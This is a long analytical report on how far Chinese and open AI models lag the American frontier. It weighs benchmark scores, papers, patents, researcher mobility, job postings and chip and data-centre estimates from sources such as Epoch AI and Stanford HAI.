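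Assessments of how models compare can differ widely. One example is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 released on 25 July 2025, which scored 145.3 in Epoch AI's table.

| Comparison | Resulting lag |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, just below it at 144.0, from late March 2025 | 4 months |
| OpenAI's o3, just above it at 146.8, from its release in April 2025 | 3 months |
| The same o3, from its announcement in December 2024 | 7 months |
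| xAI's Grok 4, at 147.4 one of the best models that July, by dividing the gap by 15 points a year | Under 2 months |

OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December and released it in April, an example of a disclosure lag that outsiders can see. The company presumably had the model before December. Measuring from the demonstration rather than the release more than doubles China's apparent lag, with the same Qwen model as the comparison.

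The scores are uncertain too, and Epoch AI publishes a range for each model. The range for Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's largest model of 2025, ran from 139.8 to 153.2, which is almost 11 months of progress at 15 points a year. Scores also change when Epoch AI recalculates the index. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.6 points in the table with data to December 2025 and 146.5 in the one from May 2026. That rise equals about six weeks of progress, although the model itself had not changed, and some American scores rose as well. Averaging over several years smooths out some of this noise, so the seven-month average is more trustworthy than any claim about a single release.

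### Open models, closed models and government tests

Most of the strongest open models are now Chinese, so comparisons of open and closed models overlap heavily with comparisons of Chinese and American ones. On Arena, the gap between open and closed models narrowed to just seven points in August 2024, then grew to 49 by March 2026, when the leading open model was Zhipu AI's GLM-5.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index. At 14 or 15 points a year, however, eight points would take between six and seven months, not four. Epoch AI compares the gap to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

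Epoch AI must therefore have used a different method to get four months, presumably checking when closed models first reached each open model's score. That method gives a short lag when the frontier has recently jumped. In the autumn of 2025 the best scores stayed close to 150 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, at about 153. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 the following April, so by this method it was only five months behind. A month later Kimi was nearly seven points behind GPT-5.5, but its lag by this method was still five months, and both are correct measures of its distance from the frontier.

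The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. According to Digital Today, a South Korean news site, the testers used nine benchmarks in five areas and found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI judged it the best Chinese model so far. It scored about 200 points above Moonshot AI's earlier Kimi K2.5 on CAISI's scale, which is different from Epoch AI's.

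CAISI's estimate of eight months is twice Epoch AI's figure for open models in the same period, but it covers one model on one set of tests, while Epoch AI's figure is an average over several months for whichever open model was best at the time. The choice of tests probably also contributes to the difference. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also controls exports of AI chips to China, so its findings on Chinese models have political uses. Still, its estimate is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI, an independent institute, found for Chinese models in earlier years.

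CAISI and Epoch AI also roughly agreed on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking. In November 2025 CAISI (2025) called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. Epoch AI scored it at 145.1, less than a point behind two of Alibaba's models, a difference too small to count as a disagreement.

The gap seems to be wider in computer security. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI) tested Moonshot AI's newest model, Kimi K3, on tasks that included writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model "significantly below" the most recent frontier models. This finding compares performance and does not translate into a lag in months.

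Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones on a version of Epoch's index restricted to computer security. The best open model was GLM-5.3. This lag is longer than the four months for general capability, but it comes from a later period and different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

All these estimates put Chinese and open models between a few months and a little over half a year behind, and a more exact figure would be hard to defend. People who say China has caught up tend to rely on Arena votes, while those who see a lasting American lead can point to harder tests. Both groups may be describing their own evidence accurately.

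### What tests of released models miss

Nearly all of these comparisons start when a company releases a model. Epoch AI's May table does list one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, but without an index score. Companies also have internal models that are on no list, and some test their models for longer than others before releasing them. Release dates can therefore mislead in the same way as publication dates. If an American company releases a model three months after finishing it and a Chinese company waits one month, a four-month gap between the releases means the Chinese model was finished six months later. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual waiting times, so this error could be as large as the lag.

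Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. A model that saw the questions during training can score well by recalling the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers can also tune a model to suit a particular test. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, critics said the company had used specially adapted versions to climb the rankings and might have trained on test questions. Meta disputed this.

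Arena is open to a subtler form of the same problem. A 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, cited by Stanford HAI, found that some developers could test several versions of a model and had access to more of the voting data than others. Training on such data improved a model's results on tests derived from Arena. A high rank might therefore partly reflect how well a company has learned what Arena's voters like.

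Some benchmark questions are wrong. Stanford HAI reports "error rates up to 42%" on widely used tests, with the highest rate for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The chart's label, "Precision@50", suggests that the percentages cover only the 50 questions that an error-finding method rated most suspicious, so the rate for a whole test may be much lower. Even a few per cent of bad questions could make the best models hard to rank, because their scores may differ by less than that.

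These faults distort a comparison between countries only if they affect one side more than the other, and we don't have good evidence on whether they do. If Chinese developers trained more heavily for public benchmarks, their models would lag further behind American ones on tests with secret questions than on published tests. Developers in both countries have the same motive to do so, since a good score brings customers and investors. The clearest public accusation in Stanford HAI's account is against an American company.

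### Copying from rivals

A company can also close a gap by learning from a rival's model, usually through distillation. Engineers send a stronger model many questions, collect its answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model also writes out its reasoning, the engineers can train on that too. Distillation has legitimate uses. DeepSeek, for example, trained several small models on the output of its own R1. Several American companies' terms of service forbid customers from using the output to build a competing model, but such terms are difficult to enforce against somebody with many accounts.

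After the release of Kimi K3, the German broadcaster DW (2026) wrote that China had gone from up to five years behind the United States to "just a few months", and that accusations of intellectual property theft had accompanied its rise. An accusation from a competitor is weak evidence. Similar answers from two models don't prove copying either, because the web is now full of text from ChatGPT and its rivals, and a new model can learn to answer like them from ordinary training data.

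If copying did explain much of the progress, a short lag in scores could understate how far behind a laboratory is in research. Learning to make a model reason well may take a laboratory years and many failed experiments. A rival that trains on the finished model's answers can skip much of that work, so its scores might be four months behind even if it would have needed two years to make the same discovery alone. The rival would still need a strong model of its own to start from, and the engineers and chips to train it.

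The measured lags fit this explanation, but they fit others equally well. A company that copies cannot begin until the original is available, so it will always be some months behind. That matches Epoch AI's record for Chinese models up to the end of 2025. The same pattern would appear if Chinese companies did all their own research with fewer chips, or if they read American papers and hired people who had worked in American laboratories.

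Copying can't fully explain DeepSeek's progress, because the company also developed a training method of its own, called GRPO. Stanford HAI credits R1 with introducing it, but DeepSeek had described it a year earlier in a paper on mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, a program scores them by fixed rules, and training favours the answers that scored above the group's average. This removes the need for a second large model to judge the answers. DeepSeek published the method, so American companies were free to learn from it too.

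Restrictions on access could help separate these explanations. When an American company limits its best model to a small group of customers for several months, a rival that depends on answers from the company's models should fall further behind, at least in the abilities that only the restricted model has, while a rival doing its own research should keep its usual pace. A single case would prove little, since the company might have restricted the model because it was an unusually large advance.

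## Papers, patents and researchers' careers

Tests of released models show how good a laboratory's products are, but not who had the ideas behind them. Papers are the traditional evidence for that. China publishes the most, while the United States narrowly leads in the most influential work. Companies look far less important when judged by papers than by models. Now that companies hold back some of their best work, job moves and job advertisements can be more informative than papers.

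### How a paper gets its country

Stanford HAI counts AI papers using OpenAlex, an open database of more than 260 million research publications. According to the appendix of its report, software compares the title and abstract of each computer-science paper with a list of research topics, 2,369 of them in AI. As with notable models, the paper counts once for each country where an author has an institution. When a paper doesn't give an author's institution, OpenAlex may infer it from the author's other recent work. If that fails, the country is listed as "unknown".

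Stanford HAI attributes 17.8% of AI publications in 2024 to China, 11.1% to Europe, 7.6% to India and 7.3% to the United States. The origin of another 39.3% is unknown. If the unknown papers came from the same places as the rest, China would have about 29%, Europe 18%, and India and the United States 12% each, but we can't check that assumption.

The unknown share jumped in 2024, probably because of a change in the information OpenAlex collects. The American share fell by three percentage points that year, probably partly because of the missing data. The American share of citations fell only slightly, from 13.0% to 12.6%. China's share of papers may be understated because the count covers only publications in English.

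Most of the 258,000 papers have little to do with frontier AI. A paper that uses a standard image classifier to spot crop disease can count as much as one that introduces a new way to train language models. Only about a quarter of the 2024 publications appeared at conferences, where machine-learning researchers usually present their best work. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) found that journals lean towards older subjects such as fuzzy logic and expert systems, while conferences favour robotics and deep learning.

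Counting whole papers also rewards international collaboration, because every partner country gets full credit. Zhou and colleagues instead used fractional counts, which split the credit for each paper. The choice matters a lot because international collaborations made up nearly half of the papers in their data by 2020.

Their main interest was in what each country specialises in. They took 494,311 papers published between 1990 and 2021, sorted them into 150 topics and calculated for each country and topic

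specialisation = (topic's share of the country's papers) / (topic's share of all papers).

A score above 1 means the country writes about the topic more than the world does on average. The United States was strong in many topics, particularly language and robotics. China specialised in computer vision and classical statistical methods, and Japan in robotics. Countries tended to move into topics close to their existing specialisms. Two topics were considered closer the more often the same authors wrote about both. Papers on a country's established topics were also more likely to become highly cited.

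This suggests that a country's past papers could help predict which field it will advance in next, but developments since 2021 show the risk of relying on them. In these data, language was a speciality of the US but not of China, yet by 2025 Chinese companies were releasing language models only months behind the American frontier.

### More selective lists

The United States does better as the lists become more selective. The last column below gives the number of American papers or citations for each Chinese one.

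| Measure | United States | China | American per Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 0.4 |
| Citations of AI publications, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | 0.6 |
| Papers accepted by a large AI conference, 2026 | About 32% | Over 42% | About 0.75 at most |
| The 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 46 | 41 | 1.1 |

The conference figures come from The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), which gives Hong Kong 7.7% of the accepted papers. It says Hong Kong and mainland China together would have more than half, so the mainland's share is over 42%. The title quotes a half-joking comment on the results by a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, who was also referring to Singapore and the many Chinese-American researchers in the United States.

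China's lead at conferences is recent. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper accepted in 2024 and 2025 by NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, and found that China had overtaken all other regions and was still growing fastest. AI World, which published the analysis, names Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs. Researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025, and researchers from Princeton and the University of Washington led the other two.

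Conferences accept papers based on a few reviewers' opinions, before anyone has used the work. Citations come later and reflect use, though researchers also cite papers out of habit, because colleagues wrote them, or because they are easy to find. According to Stanford HAI, the average American paper in 2024 drew about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. European papers averaged as many citations as American ones.

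### Why companies are disappearing from the most-cited papers

Stanford HAI lists the 100 most-cited papers from each year. It starts with the 150 that have the most citations in OpenAlex, compares them with two other databases and cuts the list by hand. Authors at American institutions contributed to 64 of the papers from 2021 and 46 of those from 2024. China's number rose from 33 to 41, and almost all of the increase came in 2024.

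Companies' papers on Stanford HAI's list fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024, although companies now release more than 90% of notable models. The six must exclude papers written jointly with universities or other bodies, which Stanford HAI counts separately, because Google alone had seven papers on the 2024 list and Microsoft had five. Companies therefore took part in at least seven of the papers, and probably more. Some of the decline could be due to a move towards joint work, rather than to companies no longer publishing their best ideas.

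Secrecy is still probably part of the explanation. Companies wrote 19 of the papers on the 2022 list, most of which came out before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 raised the commercial stakes. Google DeepMind later introduced an embargo on some of its papers. Companies still produced 11.5% of all AI publications in 2024. If they are withholding only their most valuable results, we would expect them to publish many papers but have few at the top.

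Citation lag could also affect companies' share of the 2024 list, which is the least settled because its papers have had little time to collect citations. Lag changes that share only if it affects some papers more than others. This can happen because Stanford HAI dates each paper by its latest version, so a preprint from 2021 that a journal published in 2024 counts as a 2024 paper with three extra years of citations. University researchers probably benefit more from this, because their careers depend on journal publications. One could test the effect of lag by compiling the 2024 list again in 2028 and checking whether companies' papers had moved up.

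Missing documents are a more serious problem than missing affiliations. Companies increasingly describe their models in blog posts and reports on their own websites, which a database of scholarly publications may not include even if researchers cite them often. Missing affiliations are unlikely to explain the decline, because staff checked the institutions on this list by hand.

The kind of work that researchers cite may also have changed. Australia went from two papers on the 2023 list to 14 on the 2024 list, and Australian AI research cannot have improved sevenfold in a year. Either the numbers are very noisy or different kinds of papers are making the list, perhaps survey and application papers that companies have little reason to write.

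The companies' decline may also make the American decline look larger than it was. For this list, Stanford HAI assigns organisations to the country of their headquarters, so a paper by Google staff in Zurich counts as American. If American companies accounted for nearly all of the 11-paper fall in company papers, they would explain more than half of the American drop from 64 to 46. American universities might then have held their position fairly well.

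### Patents

China granted 74.2% of the world's AI patents in 2024 and the United States 12.1%, down from 42.8% in 2015. Stanford HAI assigns each patent to the office that first granted it, so the figures show where companies seek protection and not necessarily where the inventors work.

The ranking reverses for citations. According to Stanford HAI, American patents receive 51.9% of the citations that later patents make to AI patents granted since 2010, compared with 29.8% for Chinese patents. About 19% of American AI patents are never cited, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. These figures make the United States look somewhat stronger than it is, because patents mostly cite others from the same country and American filings tend to cite more. American applicants have to tell the patent office about any relevant earlier inventions they know of.

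Neither count is much use for tracking general AI research. The examples Stanford HAI highlights are a system for sharing computing resources among services, a tool for mapping hazards and a headset display. Patent owners must also publish how their inventions work. A company that has found a better way to train its models may prefer to keep it secret, because it would struggle to prove that a rival was privately using the same method.

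### What universities still contribute

Universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and the largest share of the 100 most-cited publications every year since 2021. Stanford University and Google tied for the most papers on the 2024 most-cited list, with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, and Microsoft tied behind them. At the conference covered by The Star, Zhejiang and Peking universities were among the top four institutions, and Tsinghua University had 332 accepted papers.

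Universities build far fewer leading AI systems than companies do. Since 2014, Tsinghua and Stanford have each contributed to 26 notable models and Carnegie Mellon University to 25, while Google has contributed to 191.

Universities' main contributions to general AI now are methods, tests and people. FlashAttention, which makes Transformers run faster by moving less data inside the chip, came in 2022, mostly from Stanford researchers, who could demonstrate it without training a frontier model. Academics also wrote many of the tests that companies use to advertise their models. WebArena, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks on websites, came from Carnegie Mellon. A team at the University of Hong Kong led the work on OSWorld, which does the same for ordinary computer programs. Universities train most of the researchers companies hire. Of the leading AI authors and inventors in the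 United States, 42% have a doctorate and another 34% a master's degree.

Lack of computing power limits what academics can study. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* found that academic-only teams had become rarer in research that needs a lot of computing power, especially on foundation models. Academics had turned to open models that companies had already trained. They can study how these models behave or adapt them to new uses, but they can rarely find out how a different choice at the start of training would have changed a model, because that means training it again. Some abilities also appear only in large models, so an academic can have a good idea and be unable to show that it works at that scale.

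Small models can still compete on some tasks. Olmo 3.1 Think comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. Stanford HAI says that it gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. That result covers only some benchmarks, and the institute is much better equipped than most university departments. But better data is one area where a group without a giant data centre could plausibly make an important advance.

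### Where researchers train and work

Zeki, a British company that collects data on researchers' careers, has identified about 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, datasets or models. A third of them, 220,520, work in the United States. India has about 50,000 and Germany 49,000. Switzerland and Singapore have the most relative to their populations. Zeki calls these people top talent, but they include specialists in health care, computer security and chips, and only a small fraction could help train a frontier model.

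Stanford HAI uses Zeki's data to report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, with a fall of 80% in the last year alone. But its chart and the figures in the chapter show net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Net flow can fall sharply even if almost as many people arrive as before. Suppose 1,000 people came one year and 800 left, for a net gain of 200. If 950 then came and 928 left, the net gain would be 22, a fall of 89%, although arrivals fell by only 5%.

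The flows are also small. The figures appear to be monthly averages, with the American gain falling from a peak of 324.6 people a month in 2022 to 26 in 2025. If so, the gain was about 3,900 people in 2022 and 312 in 2025, in a country with 220,000 such researchers. The latest figure may change because people are often slow to update their online profiles after moving.

A bigger problem is that Zeki's data leave out China. The net flows for all 21 countries in 2025 add up to a gain of four people. A total that close to zero is what we'd expect if Zeki counts only moves among those countries, and it would be surprising otherwise. A researcher who moves from Beijing to California, or back, is therefore probably missing from the data. The finding supports the claim that the United States now gains few researchers from Europe, India, Canada and the other countries covered, but it doesn't show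 whether Chinese researchers have stopped coming.

Other evidence suggests that China has become more attractive to AI researchers. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told KrASIA, an Asian technology news site, that the best AI researchers had to go to the United States five or ten years ago, but that by 2025 China offered plenty of chances to do frontier work. Chinese companies set up booths at NeurIPS to recruit people who might return. One doctoral student at the University of Texas estimated from personal impressions that 70% of the Chinese researchers around him stayed in the United States and 30% went back.

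Some researchers who return to China take leading roles. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon before he founded Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for a senior post at the Chinese internet company Tencent. DeepSeek relied much less on returnees. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, looked up the researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent some time at an American institution. So although foreign training helped some Chinese laboratories, a company could build a frontier team mostly from people without it.

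### Moves between laboratories

Many frontier researchers change employers without leaving their city. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer Zeki data on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to two. The 2025 ratios were 3 for Meta, 5.7 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic. Of those who left DeepMind over the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

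SignalFire, a venture capital firm, had found a similar pattern a year earlier. Engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were more likely to move to Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to move to either company (Fortune, 2025).

Growth explains part of the difference between the ratios. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has been growing by about 152% a year and DeepMind's by 27%. In a company that more than doubles every year, most people are too new to have thought about leaving. A ratio of two also means that DeepMind is still growing.

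The number of DeepMind specialists in language models and models that combine text with images or sound almost certainly rose, though their share of the staff may have fallen. Nolan describes a net loss of these specialists because they made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. But two people joined for every one who left, so 100 leavers would include about 19 such specialists and the 200 joiners about 31.

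Zeki also found that 13 of the 29 people named on the 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, have left the company. That is roughly 11% of the group a year, which would be ordinary turnover at many technology companies. The latest departures are more interesting because three people joined the same rival within weeks. The Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic in June 2026, and his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed. Anthropic is probably planning work in the same area, although it might simply have wanted three very good researchers.

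Researchers who change laboratories take unpublished knowledge with them. They can't lawfully take code or documents, but they remember which ideas worked and which failed. A laboratory that spends six months finding out that a promising training method stops working in large models is unlikely to publish the failure. A rival that hires someone from the team can avoid repeating the experiment, and may not need to ask about it, since the new colleague will argue for doing something else. Knowing that a method works may be even more valuable, because it justifies using a lot of computing power to get the details right.

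Noam Shazeer probably has more of this knowledge than almost anyone. He co-invented the Transformer at Google and later helped lead its work on the Gemini models, until he left for OpenAI in June 2026. Nobody outside the two companies knows what OpenAI learned from him. But moves like his make it hard for any laboratory to keep a general insight to itself for long, and are one reason to expect the leading American companies to stay close in capability.

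Researchers also take knowledge out of the large laboratories when they leave to start companies. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that has raised $1.1 billion. His research stayed in London, but a map of company headquarters would show it moving from the United States to Britain, because DeepMind's parent company is American.

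The decline in DeepMind's ratio coincided with its stricter rules on publishing, and Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, thinks the rules may have made the company less attractive to research-minded staff. This is plausible because publications build a researcher's reputation. But the current and former employees who spoke to Nolan also mentioned rivals' cash offers, poor morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. The data can't separate these causes. The data also rely on public profiles and leave out managers and executives, so they may miss some of the most influential people.

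### When papers stop

A researcher who stops publishing can also be a clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists no longer published on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. An outsider could similarly look for AI researchers who used to publish regularly on a subject and have stopped, but are still at the same laboratory.

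This worked for Flyorov because physicists had few other reasons to drop such an exciting subject all at once. AI researchers may stop publishing for many other reasons, such as becoming managers, moving to product work or coming under a general embargo from their employer. The Financial Times found in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 authors over the preceding year, some to Gemini and others to subjects such as nuclear fusion. Anyone who took their silence on protein structures for a secret breakthrough would probably have been wrong. Silence is better evidence of a breakthrough when several people stop publishing at the same time and their employer is hiring more people in the same field.

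### What job advertisements reveal

Job advertisements can help to show a company's plans, even if it may prefer to hide them, because it has to describe a job well enough to attract the right people. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for experts in particular kinds of catastrophic harm. A spokesperson said the advertisements named the exact harm because this was necessary to recruit suitable candidates. Readers could therefore learn which dangers the company was preparing for.

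Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, studied the open positions at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Some of the advertisements revealed unannounced products. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, and the descriptions suggested something portable with a camera and its own AI chip. Another 21 were for chip design. DeepMind was hiring nine people for a robotics programme that appeared to include a humanoid robot with dexterous hands.

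For general AI, the most useful job advertisements were about training methods. Anthropic was recruiting for a team that builds reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Another of its teams, called Universes, worked on very realistic environments with long tasks. OpenAI wanted researchers to work on self-play, simulators and machine-generated feedback. Both companies therefore seemed to think their models needed better practice tasks. Outsiders could learn this from the advertisements without a published paper, but they couldn't learn how well the methods worked.

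Research made up only 12% of Anthropic's job openings and 7% of OpenAI's, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. OpenAI's 21 chip openings were 3% of its total, so it must have had around 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. Frontier research teams are small, and 50 good hires could make a large difference to one, so the low percentages don't mean that the companies were losing interest in research.

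Denain and Hutcheson warn that one job advertisement can lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. A company can also recruit for its most sensitive projects by approaching people privately. Advertisements are therefore better evidence that a company is working on something than a lack of them is that it isn't.

Changes in a company's job advertisements over time are easier to interpret than a single count, because the way a company writes them is likely to change slowly. Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's openings, so researchers can look up when a team started hiring. Epoch AI has also analysed 1,604 advertisements from Chinese AI companies. In some of these, Moonshot AI sought people to procure data centres and to combine rented cloud computing with centres it builds itself, plans that a count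 of its released models would not have shown.

### Non-compete terms and limits on travel

Some employers try to slow the spread of knowledge with non-compete clauses, which bar people who leave from joining a rival for a set period. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind kept some staff, particularly those working on Gemini, from joining competitors for months, and that some senior researchers had to wait a year on full pay (known as garden leave). Google said that its contracts followed market standards and that it used non-competes selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that someone from DeepMind contacted him "in despair" every week to ask how to escape the clauses.

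British law allows non-compete clauses if they are reasonable. California does not enforce them, and a 2023 law extended its ban to agreements made elsewhere. Researchers who leave OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco can therefore join a rival almost immediately, while researchers with the same skills in London may have to wait. Some of DeepMind's British staff considered moving to California for this reason, so non-competes meant to protect Google's research could push researchers out of Britain.

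If the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the American ones, a researcher who spends 12 months on garden leave comes back with knowledge that competitors may have already found for themselves. Garden leave also makes career data harder to interpret, because someone who resigns in January may not appear at a new employer until the following January. A rise in arrivals can therefore reflect decisions people made a year earlier.

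Governments can restrict researchers' movement too. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of concern that they might disclose confidential information about China's progress. The advice may have changed since then. If many researchers follow it, outsiders will lose a source of information, because people at conferences often discuss work they have not yet published.

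## Chips, data centres and the search for hidden projects

A company can keep a training method out of its papers and job advertisements, but it can't train a frontier model without a great deal of computing power, or compute, which requires thousands of chips, buildings to hold them and enough electricity for a town. Suppliers, customs offices and power companies keep records of these things, and satellites photograph the buildings. Compute is therefore the best physical trace of frontier work. Outsiders can use it to estimate how large an effort could be, but not its purpose.

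### How Epoch AI counts chips

Only a few companies design the leading AI chips, and most of them report their income to investors. The basic calculation is

number of chips = revenue from the chips / average price.

The companies rarely publish either figure for a particular chip. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI estimates them. AMD said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and press and analysts' reports put the price of its main model at $10,000 to $15,000. For Google's own chips, called TPUs, Epoch AI uses the accounts of Broadcom, which has them made. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year, and its managers have said that 65–70% of such revenue comes from custom processors like the TPU.

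Epoch AI has less information about other companies' chips. It estimates that two of Amazon's data centres, in Indiana and Mississippi, hold about 1.3 million of the company's Trainium2 chips. Analysts' reports suggest that this is around half of those in use, so Epoch AI estimates a total of 2.5 million. For Huawei, it combines outside estimates, which vary widely. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected Huawei to make about 805,000 of its two main AI chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

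Epoch AI adds different chips together by converting them to H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's top speed by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. In its *AI Chip Owners*, for example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s.

A chip's top speed is a crude measure of its usefulness. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American limits on chip exports to China, counts as only 0.15 of an H100. But *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that the H20 is better than the H100 at inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. The H20 has unusually fast memory, which the unit doesn't measure. The unit probably overstates the usefulness of Huawei's chips, since the software for Chinese chips is, according to Epoch AI, unstable and full of bugs.

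### Reading a data centre from above

Sales figures don't show where the chips went, but satellite images can help. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used high-resolution satellite images to count and measure the cooling units at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the amount of cooling limits how much power they can draw. Buildings in the north of the campus looked nearly identical to the others but had few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they were unlikely to hold AI chips. Four other buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

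Cottier and Bye then checked whether the four buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts" around them, a sign that the blades were moving. Cottier and Bye judged that three of the buildings were running.

The images do not show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI assumed that Huawei had filled each building with whatever chips it was selling about four months earlier. It also assumed that about 76% of the racks were in use, the reported rate for the area. This gave an estimate of 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

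*China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article in the Spanish technology publication Xataka, reports that Epoch AI also checked the site's electrical substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts). Both are reasonably close to the estimated 286 megawatts. They support the power estimate, but not the assumptions about chips, which are weaker.

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity, and would be far larger even if Horinger were at the top of its estimated range. Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

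### Owners, users and locations

The five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips, so they hardly appear in a list of owners. They rent from the hyperscalers and from specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much chip capacity five American-owned developers were using at the end of 2025, including what they used to serve customers.

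| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Google's total is fairly well known, but outsiders don't know how the company divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers.

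The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 30% of a world total of around 20 million. Most AI chips are therefore used for something other than frontier work, such as choosing advertisements or serving smaller companies. Even OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, and the rest for inference. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a laboratory's largest finished model is a poor guide to how much research it is doing.

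Epoch AI launched a database of chip imports in late October 2026 and updated it in November. It uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate which countries the chips ended up in. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

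*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a chip's location doesn't show who uses it, because customers can rent many AI supercomputers over the internet. The most important example is Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* finds that three sites there have about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at places linked to Chinese tenants.

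### Why China's share is 5%, 10% or 15%

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 15%. They differ mainly because they measure different things.

The lowest figure, just over 5%, is Epoch AI's estimate of the share Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. It leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, uses the same database but gets about 11% because it measures the chips' power use in gigawatts. The two figures imply that Chinese companies' chips need roughly two and a half times as much power as other chips for the same amount of calculation. Gigawatts are useful for planning an electricity grid, but they overstate the computing power of inefficient chips. Europe 2031 also forecasts a share of 15% in 2031.

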